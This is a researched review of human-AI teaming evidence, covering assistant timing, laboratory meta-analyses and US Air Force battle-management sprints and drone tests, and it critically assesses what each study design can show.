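### Choosing when to speak

A machine that volunteers information saves people from having to ask for everything, but it has to weigh the value of each message against the disruption of interrupting. According to research reviewed in *Precision Proactivity* (2025), badly timed messages frustrate people, reduce their trust and make them more likely to ignore the machine's suggestions. People may also learn not to listen to a machine that speaks at every opportunity.

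A common rule is to wait until a person's mental workload is low before passing on information. The programming assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tries to follow this rule by offering help only after a long period without editing or cursor movement, since a programmer who has just stopped typing may be thinking. This would work badly for the supervisor of an automated plant, who may sit still for an hour while watching closely. Waiting would also delay warnings that an operator needs most when she is busiest.

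People disagree about how much initiative a robot should take. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that either joined in on its own or waited for someone to address it. People with experience of language models reported solving the first two puzzles faster, but only with the robot that waited. They may have known how to phrase a good request, which helped less when the robot was also responding to the conversation around it. People new to robots rated the one that joined in as more competent, while people with experience of robots rated the one that waited as more intelligent.

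*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) has the participants in real group chats judge when an AI should have made a given contribution. It accepts several good moments for the same message, and treats lasting disagreement between participants as differences in preference rather than errors. Researchers could use the same method with operating crews, whose tasks often set deadlines that a chat lacks. For example, a drone's speed and route show when its pilot must have the height limit. Researchers could measure how often an agent sends the limit before the pilot has to ask for it, and then ask the pilot whether the message came at a bad moment.

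## Testing whole crews, from simulators to military exercises

An agent that always sends the height limit on time in an experiment may send it late in a real mission, when the radio link drops and a second crew is asking for help. How well a result applies outside the experiment depends on who took part, which machine they worked with and what they stood to lose.

For their review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2020) found 76 experiments on crews that included an autonomous agent. The review doesn't count ordinary autopilots or procedure software as autonomous agents, so it excludes much of the research on reactor crews.

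In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill reports that 70 of the 76 studies measured performance and 39 measured workload, but only 24 measured trust, 23 situation awareness, 15 coordination and six shared mental models. Researchers almost never tracked any of these over time. A typical study can therefore show that a crew scored well, but not whether its members knew what the machine was doing or would still rely on it sensibly a month later.

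Crews with an autonomous agent tended to perform worse than all-human crews. The mixed crews did better when the agent was more autonomous and when members depended on one another, and team training consistently helped. The quality of messages mattered more consistently than their number. Agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones, which is disappointing because an overloaded crew would most want help with difficult tasks.

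All of this evidence comes from laboratory studies in which teams of students, brought together for the experiment, did simulated tasks with little at stake. O'Neill adds that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw the machine as a teammate.

Newer reviews support some of these findings more than others. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) found that the effect of more autonomy depends on how the crew shares control, how smoothly responsibility shifts, and whether people can keep track of the work. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026) agrees that crews with machine members coordinate less well than all-human crews, especially when something unexpected happens. But like the earlier review, it draws heavily on simulated drone crews, so it adds little independent evidence about ships.

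### What each setting can show

Experiments with students are good at isolating causes because researchers can recruit dozens of people and change one feature of the machine while keeping the rest the same. Rebensky and colleagues, for example, rotated the order of the four levels of authority they tested so that practice did not favour any one of them. But students with an hour of training have no professional habits for the machine to disrupt, and they do not risk losing a licence.

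A Wizard of Oz study can show how people might respond to a machine that nobody has built yet, but not that engineers could build it.

Simulator experiments with licensed crews use real expertise and procedures. A reactor operator notices a wrong valve position that a student would never question. But these experiments are expensive, and many, like the one with the stuck valve, have too few crews to detect a modest effect. Crews also know that something usually goes wrong in a simulator, so they may watch more closely than they would on a quiet night shift.

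Military exercises and flight tests add real equipment and working organisations. They are the best place to discover problems that no one thought to simulate, such as a tool that can't read headquarters' message format. Their results are much harder to explain, because the people, software and scenario often all change between runs. The organisation that wants the machine usually runs the event and decides which figures to publish.

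### People alone, the machine alone, and the crew

A well-run test can still mislead if it leaves out a comparison. In the invented vehicle-labelling example, the operator improved from 80 correct labels to 83 with the software's advice. This looks like a success unless the experimenter also reports that the software scored 85 on its own.

A fair test therefore needs results for the people alone, the machine alone and the crew. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it *human augmentation* when people do better with the machine than without it, and *human-AI synergy* when the combination beats both the people alone and the machine alone.

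A review of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, compared the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two combined. To compare different tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a group's results spread around their average. On average, the combinations showed augmentation, beating people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but not synergy, because they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone.

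The average hides a large split. Where people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people. Where the AI alone did better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. Both patterns appeared in a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
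| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the machine. Participants could recognise many of the AI's mistakes about birds, but had little basis for judging its answers about hotel reviews. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. If it is right, a crew that gains from a machine today could start to lose accuracy as the machine improves, unless its members also change which decisions they check.

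The result is less discouraging for operating crews than it looks, because in more than 95 percent of the combinations a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance, as coactive design would, and they showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis also had to leave out work that neither people nor AI can do alone, such as the drone crew's photography.

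An average accuracy score also counts all errors equally. People may stay in a control room mainly to deal with a rare failure that the machine can't handle, but few experiments include such a failure. For a crew, each of the three comparisons should include runs in which the machine works and runs in which it fails. If the machine takes over somebody's seat, the "people alone" comparison should use a crew with a competent person in that seat, which is why the tests of the synthetic pilot also included novice and expert human pilots.

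### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, so it provides little evidence about today's models. Those studies may also have given people too little opportunity to learn what the machine was good at. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included a condition with that feedback.

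With feedback, the combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 on the same scale, while without feedback they did 0.17 worse. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice, with combinations gaining 0.30 with feedback and losing 0.31 without it. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out afterwards whether it led them to the right answer.

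No study in the set varied feedback deliberately, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that experiments on learning are still needed. Their reanalysis is nevertheless a good reason not to apply the 2024 average directly to a crew that works with one machine for years. Such a crew has far more than 30 trials, but it learns from them only if somebody reports the results. A crew that sends coordinates to a distant unit may never hear whether the software had identified the target correctly.

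### The Air Force's decision sprints

The largest recent exercises with professional operators are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. For two weeks in Las Vegas, software teams build tools beside them, watch them use the tools in simulated battles, and revise the code. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the first three sprints dealt with one.

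| Event | What the software did | Reported speed and volume | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, first half of 2025 | Recommended possible actions against a target | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Better, without a figure |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked weapon systems for a target | Recommendations 16 times faster and 30 times more numerous | Error rates similar to people's |
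| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up complete plans | Up to 90% faster | 97% valid for the best machine, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three in sequence | One officer's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and drew up plans | No figure | No figure |

These are the Air Force's own figures. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported the sevenfold reduction in an interview with the Dayton Daily News. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* repeats the claim that the first sprint also improved the quality of decisions.

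The sprints did include a comparison with people alone. In the first sprint, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. This order favoured the prototypes, because the operators had already practised before using them. A stronger design would have half the crews start with the prototypes.

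### Three hundred options for one target

DASH 2 is the best described of the five because a reporter watched part of it. The software had to choose a weapon system for each target, considering what was available, the weather and the risk to civilians. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one battle manager said the process took about ten minutes without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that a machine's recommendation took less than ten seconds.

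Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options during a battle, so how the software ranks them matters more than how many there are. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. If its tool offered 300 options for a target, about 90 would be unusable, and the operator would need to know whether any of those ranked near the top. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the sprints, said one correction to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

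Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. A colleague, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, welcomed suggestions he would not have thought of, such as using a satellite to investigate something instead of sending a reconnaissance aircraft into danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. That makes it harder for him to plan and to check the tools' suggestions, because he is least able to judge the most useful ones, which involve ships or satellites he doesn't know.

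### What the DASH 3 figures compare

In DASH 3, seven teams built tools that drew up complete battle plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British operators took part. According to the US military's media service DVIDS, the machines produced plans up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and 97 percent of the best machine's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of the options people produced. People typically took about 19 minutes.

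This comparison sets the best of several machines against typical human work, and picking the machine by its score tends to overstate its ability. Suppose seven equally good tools each draw up 30 plans, and every plan has a 90 percent chance of being valid. The luckiest tool will typically produce 29 valid plans, or 97 percent. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the average tool may have done noticeably worse than the winner, and the best human crew may have done better than 48 percent. DVIDS doesn't report how many plans the judges assessed or what made a plan valid.

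More importantly, the 97 percent describes the validity of the machine's recommendations, not of the plans that operators chose, changed or rejected with its help. DASH 3 produced one figure for people and one for a machine, but the published results include none for the two working together. Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently", but these numbers can't support that claim of synergy.

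The reported speeds also leave out the time an operator needs to check a plan. Ohlund said the systems produced plans in under a minute. If an operator then spent five minutes checking one, the whole job would take six minutes instead of 19. That would still save more than two-thirds of the time, which would probably matter a great deal in combat. But an operator under pressure could get the full saving by skipping the check, and this would look like a success if only speed were measured.

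DVIDS gives no scores for the operators' situation awareness, workload or trust, and describes no run in which a tool failed or gave bad advice by design. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the battle managers would have responded to one. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves.

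The evidence on trust consists of what participants said. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical and became more confident as she worked with the tools. She described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good starting point. This sounds like well-calibrated trust, since she expected the plans to need improving. One officer's comment in an official article can't show whether others expected the same or spotted the plans that needed improving.

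Researchers at the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teaming during DASH 2. The Department of War reports only that the findings confirmed AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre. Without the workload and teaming scores, outsiders can't tell whether the tools helped operators understand the battle better or only get through it faster.

### The 2026 exercises

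In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of tool for the first time, in an event called MASH. The first tool identified possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and the third built the plan around them. Different companies had written the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel joined the crews.

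Linking tools changes what operators have to watch for, because an early error can affect every later step. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated and nobody catches any of them, only about 73 percent of the plans will be sound. A plan can also look reasonable if its only fault is that it addresses the wrong problem. Operators would need to see what each tool had passed to the next, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether they could.

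Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. In that week he had also practiced, and developers had been changing the tools in response to the operators' comments. Both can improve a crew's performance, so it is impossible to tell how much the software contributed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported in July that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

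Another DASH followed that month, according to the date of a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools, with software assessing each run as it happened. An evaluator would want this comparison, but the article doesn't give its results. Frost said the data confirmed that air and space operators face the same basic mental challenges, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up their attention. It would be more useful to know how much attention it freed and what the operators did with it.

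### An F-16 that software flies

Flight tests expose a machine to real speed, fuel and sensors, with a person on board who can be hurt. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a May 2024 flight in which an AI system flew the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. He rode in the X-62A, an F-16 modified to let experimental software fly it.

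A later project, Have Remy, used the same aircraft to test how well AI could evade simulated missiles. Engineers trained the software in varied simulations and took only the best versions into the air. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, human pilots took off, handed over control with a tablet in the cockpit, and stood by to take it back.

The pilots therefore decided when to hand control to the software, which then flew the manoeuvre. These flights can show that the software handles a real aircraft and that the handover works. They reveal little about an ordinary pilot who has lost track of what the machine is doing, because a test pilot waiting for one planned manoeuvre is about as attentive as a supervisor can be. The task also involves hardly any joint work, since nobody has to negotiate a route or pass on information, and the pilot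 ideally never needs to act.

Kendall said the testers collected data, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day. This improves the machine quickly, but it gives a pilot little time to get to know any one version.

### Drone wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly with crewed fighters, are the machines closest to the wingman that Lyons and colleagues imagined. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (July 2026) reported that one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired an air-to-air missile without a live warhead, in the first such test. It had also struck a simulated target beyond the line of sight. Tests of General Atomics' YFQ-42A were due in the autumn. The article doesn't say who ordered the shot or what the drone could decide on its own.

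The Air Force is already buying the drones. Both companies received contracts in June, and the service wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. That leaves a few years to learn how a pilot can direct several drones while flying her own aircraft, but the flights made public so far have mostly tested the drones themselves.

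Evidence on whole formations comes from simulators, in which pilots sit in cockpits and fight together against simulated threats. Kendall, who led the Air Force while the programme took shape, said after leaving office that pilots with drones were soundly beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. He gave no numbers of battles or losses. The comparison is also uneven, because the side with drones has more aircraft and missiles. To find out what the drones' autonomy adds, the other side would need the same number of extra aircraft, flown remotely by people or following simple fixed routes. Even if autonomy adds nothing, the drones may still be worth buying, because a fighter pilot could benefit from missiles carried ahead of her by other aircraft.

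Airmen's reported views are mostly favourable. When Kendall asked a crew developing tactics for the drones why they weren't more resistant, a young fighter pilot told him the machines were going to save their lives. That is a reason to want drones, but it doesn't help anyone judge when to rely on a particular one. Kendall thought trust would have to build through experience, mainly in simulators, where pilots can repeat a fight many times. He looked forward to seeing the drones in Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise, and worried that the service might use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat. Setbacks would be among the exercise's most valuable results, because pilots can't judge how far to trust a machine they have only seen succeed.

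The question was still open in September 2026. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported that experts were concerned about fast, reckless enemy agents that may work under less oversight. This concern puts pressure on commanders to shorten their own side's checks, even if their crews have not learned when those checks are necessary.

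### Digital assistants in European aviation

Civil aviation has less reason to hurry, and its published work on AI assistants is at an earlier stage. The EU-funded JARVIS project is developing assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport staff. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 20 people from the project, including engineers, managers and human factors specialists.

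The workshop took 25 minutes. Participants spent three minutes writing down their own concerns about how their system would work with its operator, and three more on problems their teams had reported. They then discussed one of the assistants in small groups, and the group that listed the most challenges received a badge. Two human factors experts sorted the answers into topics and compared the topics with the National Academies' 2022 review.

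The designers raised many of the same issues as the researchers, such as how to establish trust and make the interaction smooth. They also asked whether their systems needed to be teammates at all, or would work better as tools. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues concluded that current levels of automation are not sufficient for effective teaming. A short workshop with a prize for quantity is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it can't show how common or serious they are. No pilot or controller used an assistant during the workshop, so it is evidence of what designers are struggling with, but it didn't test how a crew performs with such an assistant.
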